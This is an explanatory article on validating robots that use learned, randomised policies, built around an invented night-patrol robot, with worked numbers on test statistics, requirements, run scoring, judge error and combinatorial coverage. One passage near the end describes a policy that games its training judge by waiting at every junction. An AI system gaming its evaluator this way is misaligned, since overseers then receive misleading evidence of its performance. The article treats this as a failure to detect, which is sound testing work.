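# Validating robots that learn and choose at random among acceptable actions

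## What is being validated, and why it is hard

Validating a robot means finding out, before it operates around people, whether it will behave acceptably in its intended work. For decades, engineers wrote a robot's decision rules by hand, and a tester could read a rule and check that the robot followed it. Many newer robots learn their rules from data. They act on camera images and other sensor readings that vary in more ways than anyone could list, and some are designed to choose at random among several acceptable actions. A test of such a robot covers only a small fraction of the situations it may meet, and repeating the test may give a different result. If the robot learns more after the test, the result may no longer apply.

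Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, define an autonomous robotic system as a machine that uses artificial intelligence, has a physical presence and interacts with the real world. They hold that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that such machines are correct or to support their certification. Their claim covers autonomous robots in general, including many that neither learn nor choose at random.

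The course text *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* describes validation as ensuring that a design meets the user's needs, and verification as ensuring that the product follows its specification. If a specification requires a robot to stop one metre short of any person, a robot that always does so passes verification. But if stopping there makes it block the fire exit every evening at the change of shift, it fails validation, and the fault is in the specification.

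### The policy, and an invented robot that has one

Validation tests the policy, the learned rule that chooses an action based on what the robot has sensed so far. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives the standard definition. Let h be the history of all sensor readings and actions so far, ending with the latest reading. Given h, the policy assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible action a, and these probabilities add up to 1. A policy is deterministic if, for every history, exactly one action has a probability above zero. Otherwise it is stochastic, and the same history can lead to different actions. The literature on robot patrols uses the same definition. In *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (2009), the patroller's strategy maps each history to a probability distribution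 over the places it may move to next.

Now take a patrol robot, invented for illustration, as are all its numbers. It goes round an industrial site at night with a camera, and at junctions it meets people and vehicles. When something stands in a junction with room on both sides, its policy gives these probabilities:

| Action | π(a \| h) |
|---|---|
| pass left | 0.50 |
| pass right | 0.30 |
| wait | 0.15 |
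| turn back | 0.05 |

The support of the policy in that situation is the set of actions with a probability above zero, which here includes all four. If a parked lorry blocks the left side, the history is different and the probabilities should be different. An action with a probability of one in a million still belongs to the support, which matters if the action is dangerous, such as driving into the lorry. The operator wants the robot to choose at random so that intruders cannot predict it, and retrains the policy on the robot's own logs.

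A scenario is one specified test situation, such as a junction with a cyclist coming from the right in the rain. A run is one execution of the robot in one scenario. Testers of conventional sequential software hardly need this distinction because every run of a scenario is the same, but the patrol robot produces many different runs from one scenario. The robot makes its random draws with a pseudo-random generator, whose whole sequence is determined by a starting number called the seed, so a tester who fixes the seed gets the same draws again.

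### Why anyone would build a robot that chooses at random

Letting a robot choose at random among acceptable actions looks perverse to engineers from older safety fields. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes the testing problems that random planners cause. A reader with many years in railway signalling commented that this was like asking how to make Russian roulette safe without removing the bullet. The complaint is fair when the randomness has no benefit, but quite often it has one.

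Patrolling is the clearest case. Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, imagine four robots circling a 100-metre closed fence at one metre per second. If they are evenly spaced and all move the same way, they visit every point once every 25 seconds, and no other arrangement visits the least-visited point more often. But an intruder who needs 20 seconds to get through and knows the routine can start just after a robot passes and always get through five seconds before the next one arrives. If the robots sometimes turn round at random, the intruder can't be sure of getting through at any spot.

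The same analysis shows that the value of randomness depends on how long an intruder needs compared with the time a robot takes to travel the gap between neighbouring robots. If the intruder needs longer than that, a robot on a fixed circuit will meet them anyway. If they need less than roughly half that time, they can always find a spot that no robot could reach in time. Random turning makes the difference between those two limits, which for this fence are about 13 and 25 seconds, and Agmon and colleagues compute the turning probability that maximises the chance of detection at the weakest spot. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) likewise treats a fully deterministic patrol as being at an obvious disadvantage against an intelligent attacker. A validator therefore has to check the randomness too, because a patrol robot that had drifted into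 passing left 99 times in 100 would have failed at its job even if it never touched anyone.

A robot may also need to choose at random because it lacks information. If it can observe the full state of its world, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any other policy. This no longer holds if the robot cannot observe the full state and keeps no memory. Montúfar and colleagues describe a maze in which the robot senses only the walls next to it, so two cells look alike. A memoryless robot that always makes the same move in those cells never reaches the goal, but one that picks east or west at random does.

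Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example in which choosing at random does much better than always choosing the same action. It has two actions and two states that look identical. In each state, the right action earns R and moves the system to the other state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves the state unchanged. Always choosing the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step, whereas choosing by coin toss averages zero. The gap between them grows without limit as R grows, provided that future payoffs count for enough. A robot that can remember its last action does better than both by alternating the two actions, which loses R at most once and earns R at every step after that. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) states that, in general, the more the agent knows about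 the state, the less random its best policy needs to be.

Learning also needs random choice, since a robot finds out nothing about actions it never tries. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, is guaranteed to converge only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The exploring policy that Singh and colleagues analyse therefore gives every action a probability above zero in every state, including states where an action would hurt somebody. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but on a site with people it is a reason to keep the exploring policy separate from the deployed one.

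Lastly, some policies are random because of how they generate actions, and this randomness may serve no purpose at the site. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and refines it, step by step, into a short movement. Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. They can build a command piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a computed probability distribution, though a designer can instead have the model take the most likely piece each time. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, reports that these models are scaling rapidly.

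The remedy depends on why the robot acts randomly. A developer can switch exploration off before deployment, and better sensors or some memory may remove the need to guess. A generative policy can run with a fixed seed, though this loses some variety. The patrol robot's randomness has to stay, so its validator must test the robot without removing it.

### Inputs that nobody can list

The patrol robot's camera delivers grey images of 640 by 480 pixels, each with one of 256 levels, so there are 256^307,200, or about 10^739,811, possible images. Testing a billion of them would leave almost all of them untested. The policy also acts on histories of images, and for one minute at ten images a second, the exponent rises to about 444 million.

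This number overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those images are grey static that no working camera will ever deliver. The validator cares only about the images that the site can produce, including those taken at night, in fog or with a smear on the lens. That set is far smaller, but nobody can list it, and it is still far too large to test one image at a time.

A few thousand well-chosen images can stand for the rest if the system treats similar images similarly, but with learned perception that assumption needs evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black point to detectors that fail after slight haze or defocus, and to pedestrians whom a system detects in one image but misses in another that a person could barely distinguish from the first. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, warn that what looks almost the same to people does not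 necessarily predict how a learned system will respond.

The difficulty is older than deep learning. In *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew heavily on NASA's experience, Menzies and Pecheur (2004) observed that a test suite can exercise only a very limited portion of an AI program's possible configurations. They added that it is very hard to assess how much the suite has covered, and so to measure the remaining risk.

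### One run passes, and the next may not

Suppose a forklift is following close behind the patrol robot, so that turning back leads to a collision while the other three actions are harmless. The robot will pass this test 95 times in 100 on average, and its chance of passing ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The number of runs needed to detect such a failure reliably is a statistical question, and for rare failures it is discouragingly large.

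A robot can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a pedestrian who is unhurt because a random path planner happened to pick a path that did not cross theirs. Similarly, if the patrol robot happened to go left around a person its camera never detected, the log would look like a successful test. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that a credible safety argument probably has to show that the system passed each type of test because it operates safely, which a count of passes alone cannot show.

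Menzies and Pecheur sort the sources of such variation by who controls them. External nondeterminism comes from the environment, through messages, events and sensor data that a tester can in principle set. Internal nondeterminism comes from the system itself, either because concurrent processes run in varying order or because the program deliberately chooses at random. The tester does not control this internal variation, so the same test case may produce different results on different runs, and it is hard to tell how many internal choices the tests have covered.

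The Remote Agent, software that controlled NASA's Deep Space One probe without help from the ground, is a cautionary case. It went through about 610 documented tests before launch, some 570 of them on simulators that ran faster than real time. When it first took control in flight, it froze because two concurrent threads deadlocked under a timing that had never occurred in testing. NASA reactivated the software two days later, and it went on to meet all its objectives. The failure came from thread scheduling rather than a deliberate random choice, but testers face the same problem in both cases because a system can have a path to failure that no test happens to follow.

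Koopman and Wagner say that testers who carefully control the random number generator, for example by fixing its seed, may be able to reproduce a behaviour in a unit test, which exercises one component on its own. This is harder with a complete robot, which is generally sensitive to its initial conditions. If a wheel slips slightly, the next camera image differs and the probabilities of the robot's actions change, so the same random number can produce a different action. Koopman and Wagner call reproducible tests essentially impossible in some real systems, and report that testers spend significant effort forcing or tricking a robot into showing the behaviour they want to examine.

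### Learning replaces the thing that was tested

Everything so far assumes that the robot on site runs the same policy that was tested. Once the patrol robot retrains on its logs, it runs a different function π from the one the evidence was about. Adaptation might therefore make any earlier certification obsolete, as Menzies and Pecheur warned. Retraining can also change behavior in situations the new data didn't cover, because a neural network uses the same weights for many situations. For example, retraining on a month of foggy nights at the north gate can alter what the robot does at the south gate at noon.

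Safety engineering commonly follows the V model, a process that ties every requirement to a test that checks it. Koopman and Wagner argue that the training data are in effect the requirements of a learned system, since the learning software is only a framework. The data are therefore safety-critical, and someone has to know whether they are complete. If a moderately rare case is missing, the robot might not do what its makers expect, and no document will show that the case is missing.

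When a robot retrains on its own logs, its past behavior becomes part of its requirement. If it took a corner too tightly throughout March without incident, the April policy may have learned that this is the normal way to take that corner, even though nobody changed a specification. Anyone reviewing the policy could call this an error only by comparing it with a written requirement that is independent of the data.

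Freezing the policy removes the problem while the freeze lasts. Many developers could accept this, though a robot on a changing site will eventually need retraining. A robot that learns online, while in use, never has a frozen version to test.

### How the difficulties compound

Each difficulty is harder to handle because the others keep changing, since the robot's actions affect what it senses next. In the formal treatment by Montúfar and colleagues, the long-run share of time that the system spends in each state depends on the policy. A tester therefore has no fixed population of inputs that could be sampled just once.

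Random choice multiplies the number of paths the robot can take. On a round with 20 encounters and four possible actions at each, the patrol robot has 4^20 possible action sequences, about 1.1 trillion, even if the weather and the behaviour of everyone on the site are exactly the same each time. Some inputs occur only on rare paths. When the robot turns back, for example, it drives towards traffic that was following it and sees vehicles head-on in lanes where it normally sees them from behind. Its logs contain very few of these images, so the policy has had the least training on what follows turning back, its least frequent action. Ordinary test drives will also contain few examples.

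Suppose the policy also learns, and the robot gets into trouble only when it turns back at two consecutive junctions and meets the same van twice in a narrow lane. If it turns back at each junction with an independent probability of 5%, it does so twice in a row at one in 400 pairs of junctions. If retraining raises that probability to 10%, this happens at one in 100 pairs, and the rate of trouble quadruples. A tester who looks at one junction at a time would see only a modest shift between actions that are all acceptable there.

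Singh and colleagues point out that when a robot observes the full state, Q-learning reaches the same answer whatever policy the robot follows while learning, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. This no longer holds when part of the state is hidden, because the policy followed during learning affects how often each hidden state lies behind a given observation. What the patrol robot learns next therefore depends on how it has been behaving, and scenarios drawn from its old logs test the new policy mostly in situations that the previous policy got into.

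### What has changed since 2004 and 2016

Menzies and Pecheur thought that enough methods were readily available to check AI software. For random choice, they proposed instrumenting the program so that a tester can see its internal choices and set them like any other input. That advice still applies to the patrol robot, whose developers can record every draw and build a test hook that forces the 5% action whenever they want to see it. Their optimism also rested on what they called the funnel assumption, that a few variables control most of what a nondeterministic program does. Their evidence for it came from fields such as scheduling, diagnosis and logical satisfiability, and extending it to a large neural network that acts on camera images would require new evidence.

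Repeatability has become easier to achieve in simulation but is still about as hard on hardware, where wheels slip. *No Free Checker* notes that real runs also take physical time, which limits large-scale sampling. The input space cannot shrink, so the way around its size is to prove properties of whole regions of inputs at once. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports substantial progress on such proofs, but finds that many current tools handle only restricted kinds of feedforward networks of shallow or moderate depth. Modern robot policies are larger and more complex.

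The problem of requirements hidden in training data has, if anything, grown, because a developer who starts from a large pre-trained model inherits requirements from data that someone else collected. Random choice also rules out the usual fallback of comparing the robot's output with the right answer. Koopman, Kane and Black observe that such systems have no single correct answer, so an algorithm must decide whether a given response was acceptable, and this algorithm, the test oracle, then becomes safety-critical itself. *No Free Checker*, which surveys roughly 150 works, finds that the physical world lacks the well-defined, easily applied criteria of success that mathematics and code have. For the patrol robot, somebody has to supply these criteria by writing down which of its four actions are acceptable at a given junction and how often it may take each.

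## Writing a requirement that accepts several actions

In a conventional test, the test oracle compares a program's output with an answer worked out beforehand. The oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing that answer for a given input. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described one way around it, which is to write a second program independently, run both on the same input and investigate when their outputs differ.

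Neither method works on the patrol robot. At a junction with room on both sides, a tester who expects "pass left" would fail a faultless robot half the time. Comparing it with a second robot is worse. Two identical copies of the policy that choose actions independently agree with probability 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, so they would disagree in almost two tests out of three.

### Permitted actions, mission risk and the intended mix

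The most direct alternative to a single right answer is a list of what the robot may do. For each situation s on the site, let A(s) be the acceptable-action set, meaning the actions that the requirement permits there. With a lorry parked on the left, A(s) is {pass right, wait, turn back}. With a forklift close behind and room on both sides, it is {pass left, pass right, wait}. The support requirement then reads:

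*For every situation s in the operating domain, and every history h that the robot could have in s, π(a | h) > 0 only if a is in A(s).*

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which the robot may work. The set of acceptable actions, A(s), depends on the actual situation s, because a set based on what the robot has sensed would let it drive into a cyclist its camera missed. If the patrol robot has no rear sensor, its history may be the same whether or not a forklift is behind it, so its policy must choose only actions that are acceptable in both cases. The operator must then either forbid turning back altogether or fit a rear sensor.

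Some hazards remain whatever the robot chooses. A brake can fail, or a person can trip over the robot while it waits. For these, the operator can limit the probability of harm over a whole mission:

*P(the robot injures someone during one night's patrol) ≤ 1 in 100,000.*

This probability covers both the robot's random choices and everything that may happen on the site, so computing it requires a model of how often people, vehicles and fog appear. The limit is also the natural choice when every available action carries some risk and the set of acceptable actions would be empty.

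If the randomness has a purpose, the operator also needs a mix requirement. Let q(a) be the intended probability of action a, here the 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 of the original policy:

*At a junction with room on both sides and nothing behind, π(a | h) differs from q(a) by at most 0.05 for every action a.*

A drift to passing left 99 times in 100 breaks this rule. An operator who cares only about unpredictability can set a minimum for randomness instead of fixing the proportions. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal entropy, which adds up how uncertain each choice is, given everything that came before it. The patrol robot's mix has an entropy of about 1.65 bits per choice, out of a possible 2 bits for four actions. After the drift to 99% left, the entropy is less than 0.1 bits per choice.

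Making a robot less predictable usually makes it less efficient. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) gives the example of a designer who wants to know how much longer patrols must take on average for the route to be diverse enough to be hard to predict. An operator should ask for the added time before choosing q.

The three requirements need different evidence. A single recorded draw of a forbidden action shows that the robot violates the support requirement, but a single injury does not show that the mission risk exceeds 1 in 100,000. No single run can violate the mix requirement. As Fremont and Seshia (2018) note in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, randomness requirements in general concern the distribution of a system's behaviours rather than any one behaviour. Checking the mix therefore takes a statistical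 test on many draws.

Fremont and Seshia also show how to build a controller that meets several such requirements together. Their work extends the framework in *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) to systems that must respond to an opponent. In their example, a surveillance drone on a 7 by 7 grid must visit four locations in 30 moves and never collide with a second, possibly hostile drone. It must also have a probability of at least 3/4 of not visiting any of the four locations twice, and no behaviour may have a probability above a limit ρ. Setting ρ to 1/5 would force the drone to have at least five ways of doing its job. The smallest ρ that the method could achieve was 2.2 × 10⁻¹².

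The requirements can also conflict. If vehicles block both sides of the junction and a forklift stands behind, waiting is the only acceptable action, so the robot cannot mix actions. Fremont and Seshia measure how much choice a system has by counting the different acceptable courses it can guarantee whatever its opponent does. In their example game, two players take turns raising, lowering or leaving a counter that starts at zero, for four moves in all. The system can guarantee four different plays that keep the counter between −2 and 2, but only one that also ends at zero or above. For the patrol robot, the operator should limit the mix requirement to junctions where A(s) is large enough, and state that the support requirement takes priority when the two conflict.

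### What a ban on forbidden actions costs and gains

If the policy gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.0001 at each decision, the probability that the robot takes that action at least once in 10,000 independent decisions is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A patrol robot that makes 200 decisions a night makes 10,000 of them in 50 nights.

This policy fails the support requirement but may still meet the limit on mission risk. If one in 10,000 of these forbidden actions injures somebody, the risk per night is about 200 × 0.0001 × 0.0001, or two in a million, well inside the operator's limit. The support requirement is therefore stricter about what the robot chooses. Many learned policies fail it as trained, because a neural network that picks from a list of actions usually ends with a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. To meet the requirement,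 the developer has to remove forbidden actions after the network has scored them.

Choosing at random does not affect safety if every permitted action is safe, including in what it leads to. Let S be a set of situations in which nobody is being harmed. For each situation s in S, let A(s) contain only those actions after which the next situation is certain to be in S, whatever people and vehicles do within stated limits. If A(s) is never empty, a robot that starts in S and takes only permitted actions is still in S after each step, so it stays there for the whole mission, whichever permitted actions it draws.

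The validator then doesn't need to know which seed the generator used, or whether the draws are independent, as the 63% figure assumed. Safety also doesn't depend on whether the robot passes left 50% or 99% of the time. It does depend on A(s) and the stated limits being correct, and a limit that assumes people walk may not hold at a site where they sometimes run.

### Actions that are safe one at a time

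An engineer who fills in A(s) junction by junction, looking only at the next second, can easily allow actions that are acceptable individually but dangerous in sequence. Suppose a van is approaching and the patrol robot draws a new action every second. Passing on either side is fine, but a robot that sets off to the left, swings right and then goes left again stays in the middle of the lane, in front of the van. With the probabilities above, the chance that two consecutive draws are one left and one right is 2 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 30%, so this would happen on most nights.

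Fremont and Seshia's counter game has the same structure. Raising the counter by one is harmless when it is at zero, but three raises in a row take it past its limit of 2. Their rule therefore applies to the whole sequence of moves.

The patrol robot's designers can make A(s) depend on what the robot has already begun, so that once it has started to pass left, only continuing left or waiting is acceptable. Alternatively, they can let the robot draw an action once per junction and carry out the whole manoeuvre, though it then needs a way to abort if a cyclist appears. With either change, the requirement still needs a deadline, because waiting may be acceptable every time the robot chooses it, and the robot could then stay at the same junction indefinitely.

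### Scoring a whole run

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about how measured quantities change over time, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* traces it to work by Maler and Nickovic in 2004. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, such as "the distance to the nearest person is at least 1 metre". The writer combines these with "and", "or" and "not", and with "always", "eventually" and "until", which can each be limited to a set period. The rule against swerving becomes "always, if the robot has started to pass left, it does not move right until it is clear of the junction". The deadline for waiting becomes "always, if the robot enters a junction, it eventually leaves within 60 seconds".

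A run can do more than pass or fail such a rule. It also has a satisfaction margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and whose size shows by how much. For "distance at least 1 metre", the margin at any moment is the distance minus 1. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose the patrol robot passes a guard and logs these distances:

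| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Distance minus 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Under the rule "always at least 1 metre", the run's margin is the smallest entry in the bottom row, −0.1, so the robot broke the rule by 10 centimetres. A more lenient rule might let the robot come closer if it returns to at least 1 metre within two seconds. To score the run under that rule, we take the largest entry in each window of three readings, which gives 1.4, 0.5 and 1.0, and then the smallest of those, which gives a margin of +0.5. The same run now passes, but the calculation doesn't show which rule is right for the guard.

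Margins are useful for a robot that acts at random because repeated runs of one scenario produce a range of margins. If 100 runs all pass but some by only two centimetres, the margins show near-failures that a count of passes would hide. However, a margin reflects only the worst moment of a run, and margins for different rules are not comparable when one is in metres and another in seconds.

### Regulators' rules for a policy that nobody can inspect

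A validator can compute margins from recorded behaviour without access to the policy. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for a regulator, which is a role in the method rather than an actual authority. The regulator writes the rules in signal temporal logic, scores recorded runs against them and reports three numbers per rule: overall performance across all runs, the worst margin in any run, and the average margin among the runs that broke the rule. If the worst violation is far more severe than the average one, the regulator asks for a study of edge cases. If violations are frequent or severe, the regulator asks for a better policy, and the designer changes the training rewards and trains further.

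Sakano and colleagues tried this on a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart and on another that steers a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, in simulation. In the game they recorded 100 runs under identical conditions, so all the variation came from the policy's own random choices. After retraining, every rule was easier to satisfy:

| Rule | Runs that satisfy it, before → after | Worst margin, before → after |
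|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
| Game: if off the track, return within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
| Game: in a sharp turn, do not accelerate until it levels out | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

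The average gain in this table is 39.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is 43.8, apparently because a caption lists the gain for the robot's turning rule as 53 points when the table shows 27. Sakano and colleagues also tested a physical TurtleBot3 at half speed in a smaller area. They report a smoother path after retraining but give no table of satisfaction rates.

I think the right-hand column matters more than the average.

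On the off-track rule, 99 runs out of 100 now pass, but the one failure is as bad as any before retraining. For half of the rules, the worst violation did not improve. A validator of a patrol robot that works near people would want to replay the few failing runs before relying on the pass rate. Sakano and colleagues state that their method does not address input coverage or rare events, so it scores only the runs the tester supplies.

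### Rules about pairs of tests

Testers who can't specify the right behaviour in a situation can sometimes still say how it should change when the situation changes. They call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines it as a necessary property of several inputs and their outputs taken together. The tester runs a source test, alters its input to make a follow-up test, and checks whether the two outputs satisfy the relation.

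Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested five models that control simulated robot arms. They used five relations, which are rules for how the arm's path should respond to a change in the instruction or scene. If the robot is told to pick up an apple, replacing "pick" with "grab", changing the brightness or adding an irrelevant object should leave the path much the same. Telling the robot not to pick up the apple should change the path, and moving the apple should change it roughly in proportion. From 1,864 tests in which the robots had passed a check of the final state, they made 9,320 follow-up tests. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres between paths, 1,991 follow-up tests broke a relation but passed the final-state check, 1,776 failed only that check, and 2,519 failed both.

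These counts are a poor measure of how often the robots misbehave, because Valle and colleagues chose the tolerances from the distances they observed. The 0.2-metre tolerance was about the median distance, so roughly half of the pairs had to exceed it. The kinds of failure are more informative, because the relations exposed jerky movements, detours and collisions in runs that ended in the right final state.

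The patrol robot may go left in one run and right in the next even when nothing has changed, so its relations have to compare distributions of actions rather than single paths. A convenient measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose that dimming the floodlights slightly changes the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.46, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.06. The distance is (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.04, which satisfies a relation that allows a distance of up to 0.05.

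Other relations should require a change in the probabilities, since a policy that ignored its camera would pass every test that requires them to stay the same. If a lorry appears on the left, the probability of passing left must fall to zero. If the tester mirrors the whole scene, the probabilities of left and right should swap. The patrol robot would fail the mirror test if it were more likely to pass left in both versions. The operator would then have to decide whether the policy is biased or the site has a keep-left rule that makes the relation wrong.

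### Who decides whether a run passed

To apply these rules to each run, a person can watch the video, a program can check a written rule, or a learned model can judge the images. The survey *No Free Checker* adds a fourth group, which uses signals inside the robot's own policy or its learned model of the world, such as uncertainty. It compares the groups by availability (how early, how often and with how few resources they can give verdicts) and by credibility (how informative a high score is about the task). Its main finding is that credibility tends to fall as availability rises, though this is a pattern drawn from the literature, not a measured correlation. Written rules are a partial exception. They take few resources to run and can give strong guarantees, but only where the rule and the measurements behind it fit the task.

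A rule can use the exact position of every object in simulation, but on the real site it depends on estimates from cameras or other sensors. A rule can also measure the wrong thing. *MANGO* (2026) criticises checks that judge a robot only by the final state and ignore the actions that led there. Such a check would pass a patrol robot that reached the gate after clipping a guard's elbow.

Learned judges make more obvious mistakes. *No Free Checker* reports that large general-purpose models have classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. It also describes one judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between real video and video generated by a world model. People make mistakes too, and the survey finds that studies using human verdicts as the reference seldom report how often those verdicts are wrong.

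The judge therefore needs its own error rates, one for each kind of mistake. Let f be the true failure rate, m the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and g the share of good runs that it fails. The measured failure rate is then

f(1 − m) + (1 − f)g.

Suppose the patrol robot fails in 2% of runs and the judge misses 30% of those failures. If the judge never marks a good run as a failure, the measured failure rate is 1.4%, which is below the true rate. If the judge also marks 1% of good runs as failures, the measured rate is 2.38%. This is close to the true rate, but about 41% of the reported failures are false alarms. If a person reviews every reported failure and removes the false alarms, the measured rate drops back to 1.4%. Someone also has to review a sample of the passes to find the missed failures.

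If the team knows m and g, it can recover f by subtracting g from the measured rate and dividing the result by 1 − m − g. To estimate m, it can stage failures, for instance by steering the robot too close to a dummy 50 times and counting how many of those runs the judge passes. The staged failures need to resemble the real ones. A judge that uses the robot's own camera will miss the same people the robot misses, so for that kind of failure m may be close to 1, and extra runs will not reveal the problem.

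Training against a judge makes its errors matter more, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *No Free Checker* proposes scoring the policy before and after training with judges that were not used in training, then dividing the gain they measure by the gain the training judge measures. The ratio is near 1 if the other judges measure about the same improvement and near 0 if they measure none. For example, a patrol robot retrained only to stay a metre away from people could score perfectly by waiting at every junction, but a second judge that counted completed rounds would detect the problem.

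## Dividing the input space and measuring coverage

Even with a written requirement and a judge for each run, a validator still has to choose which situations to test. The patrol robot could receive far more images than anyone can list, so its validator describes the site in words and numbers and picks tests from that description.

### What a description includes and leaves out

The description starts with parameters, the features of a situation that could change what the robot should do or what it can sense. The validator gives each parameter a range, divides the range into values, and uses the site's logs to estimate how often each value occurs. Four of the patrol robot's twelve parameters might look like this:

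| Parameter | Values and their share of encounters |
|---|---|
| Obstacle | person 45%, forklift 25%, lorry 18%, cyclist 9%, several at once 3% |
| Weather | dry 66%, light rain 18%, heavy rain 9%, snow 5%, fog 2% |
| Light | floodlit 55%, partly lit 25%, dark 12%, headlight glare 6%, flickering lamp 2% |
| Distance at first sight | under 6 m 5%, 6–12 m 15%, 12–20 m 30%, 20–40 m 35%, over 40 m 15% |

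*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that continuous quantities such as distance have to be divided into a finite set of values. The divisions should fall where the right behaviour changes. If the robot needs 6 metres to stop, a single value covering 5 to 10 metres would mix distances at which it can brake in time with distances at which it can't. The range also needs limits. If the operator rules out patrols in deep snow, the validator can skip ordinary patrol tests in those conditions but must test that the robot detects the snow and stops.

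*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) treats each operating state as a combination of such factors, so the number of states is the product of the number of values each factor can take. Twelve parameters with five values each give 5^12, or 244,140,625 combinations. Their frequencies show which of them matter most in practice. It is safer to count combinations in the logs than to multiply the frequencies of separate factors, because the factors may not be independent. If weather and obstacle were independent, cyclists in fog would make up 0.02 × 0.09, or 0.18%, of encounters, but cyclists may stay at home in fog, or all arrive at a shift change when the fog is thickest. The paper also allows a weight for consequences, so that a rare encounter with a cyclist can count for more than a common one with a parked lorry.

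Two scenes can match on all twelve parameters and still get different actions from the policy. For example, the parameters may not distinguish a guard in a reflective vest from a guard in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. If the camera detects only the guard in the vest, the policy treats the junction with the other guard as empty. If one in 20 scenes with this description contains a dark coat, 20 tests drawn at random from such scenes have a 36% chance of including none. A simulator that puts every guard in a vest will never include one.

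To check whether one scene represents the others with the same description, the validator can hold the twelve parameters fixed, vary coats, puddles and backgrounds, and compare the action probabilities by total variation distance. A large distance means the description needs another parameter or finer divisions of an existing one. The check covers only details that someone thought to vary.

### Covering every pair and triple

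Twelve parameters with five values each give 244 million scenarios, too many to run on a real site. Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of values of any two parameters, or of any three, appear in at least one test. The twelve parameters form 66 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,650 value pairs, and 220 triples with 125 combinations each, or 27,500 value triples.

Each test sets all twelve parameters, so it covers 66 value pairs and 220 value triples. Covering all 1,650 pairs therefore takes at least 1,650 / 66 = 25 tests, and covering all the triples takes at least 125. The true minimums are higher because, with this many parameters, some combinations have to repeat. Testers call a list of tests that covers every pair or every triple a covering array. By comparison, 125 random scenarios, with all values equally likely, would cover only about 63% of the triples on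 average.

The same counting works on existing data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a data set. "Valid" excludes impossible combinations, such as a floodlit junction during a power cut. If a month of the patrol robot's logs contained 1,485 of the 1,650 value pairs, the logs' pair coverage would be 90%. A list of the 165 missing pairs would be more useful than the percentage, because the validator could stage those pairs.

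### How many parameters a fault involves

The case for stopping at pairs or triples is based on failures of conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 of which had enough information to show what conditions triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of these 109 flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions at once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pairwise testing could identify between 50% and 97% of faults in different investigations, which puts medical devices at the favourable end.

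One or two parameters cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more, a pattern that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the interaction rule. NIST (2016) reported in a bulletin that neither its researchers nor others had found a failure involving more than six. If no failure involves more than t parameters, then testing every combination of t parameters is in a sense as good as testing everything. But a tester cannot know t in advance for a new system. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a NIST page that collects the evidence for the rule, calls that evidence "certainly not conclusive".

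The rule may well not hold for learned policies. A conventional program typically fails in a branch that it enters when a few conditions hold together, so setting a few parameters is enough to trigger the failure. A neural network adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so many small influences can combine to produce a wrong output. The rule also assumes that a bad combination causes a failure every time it is tested, but cyclists in fog might be a problem only when the patrol robot chooses to turn back.

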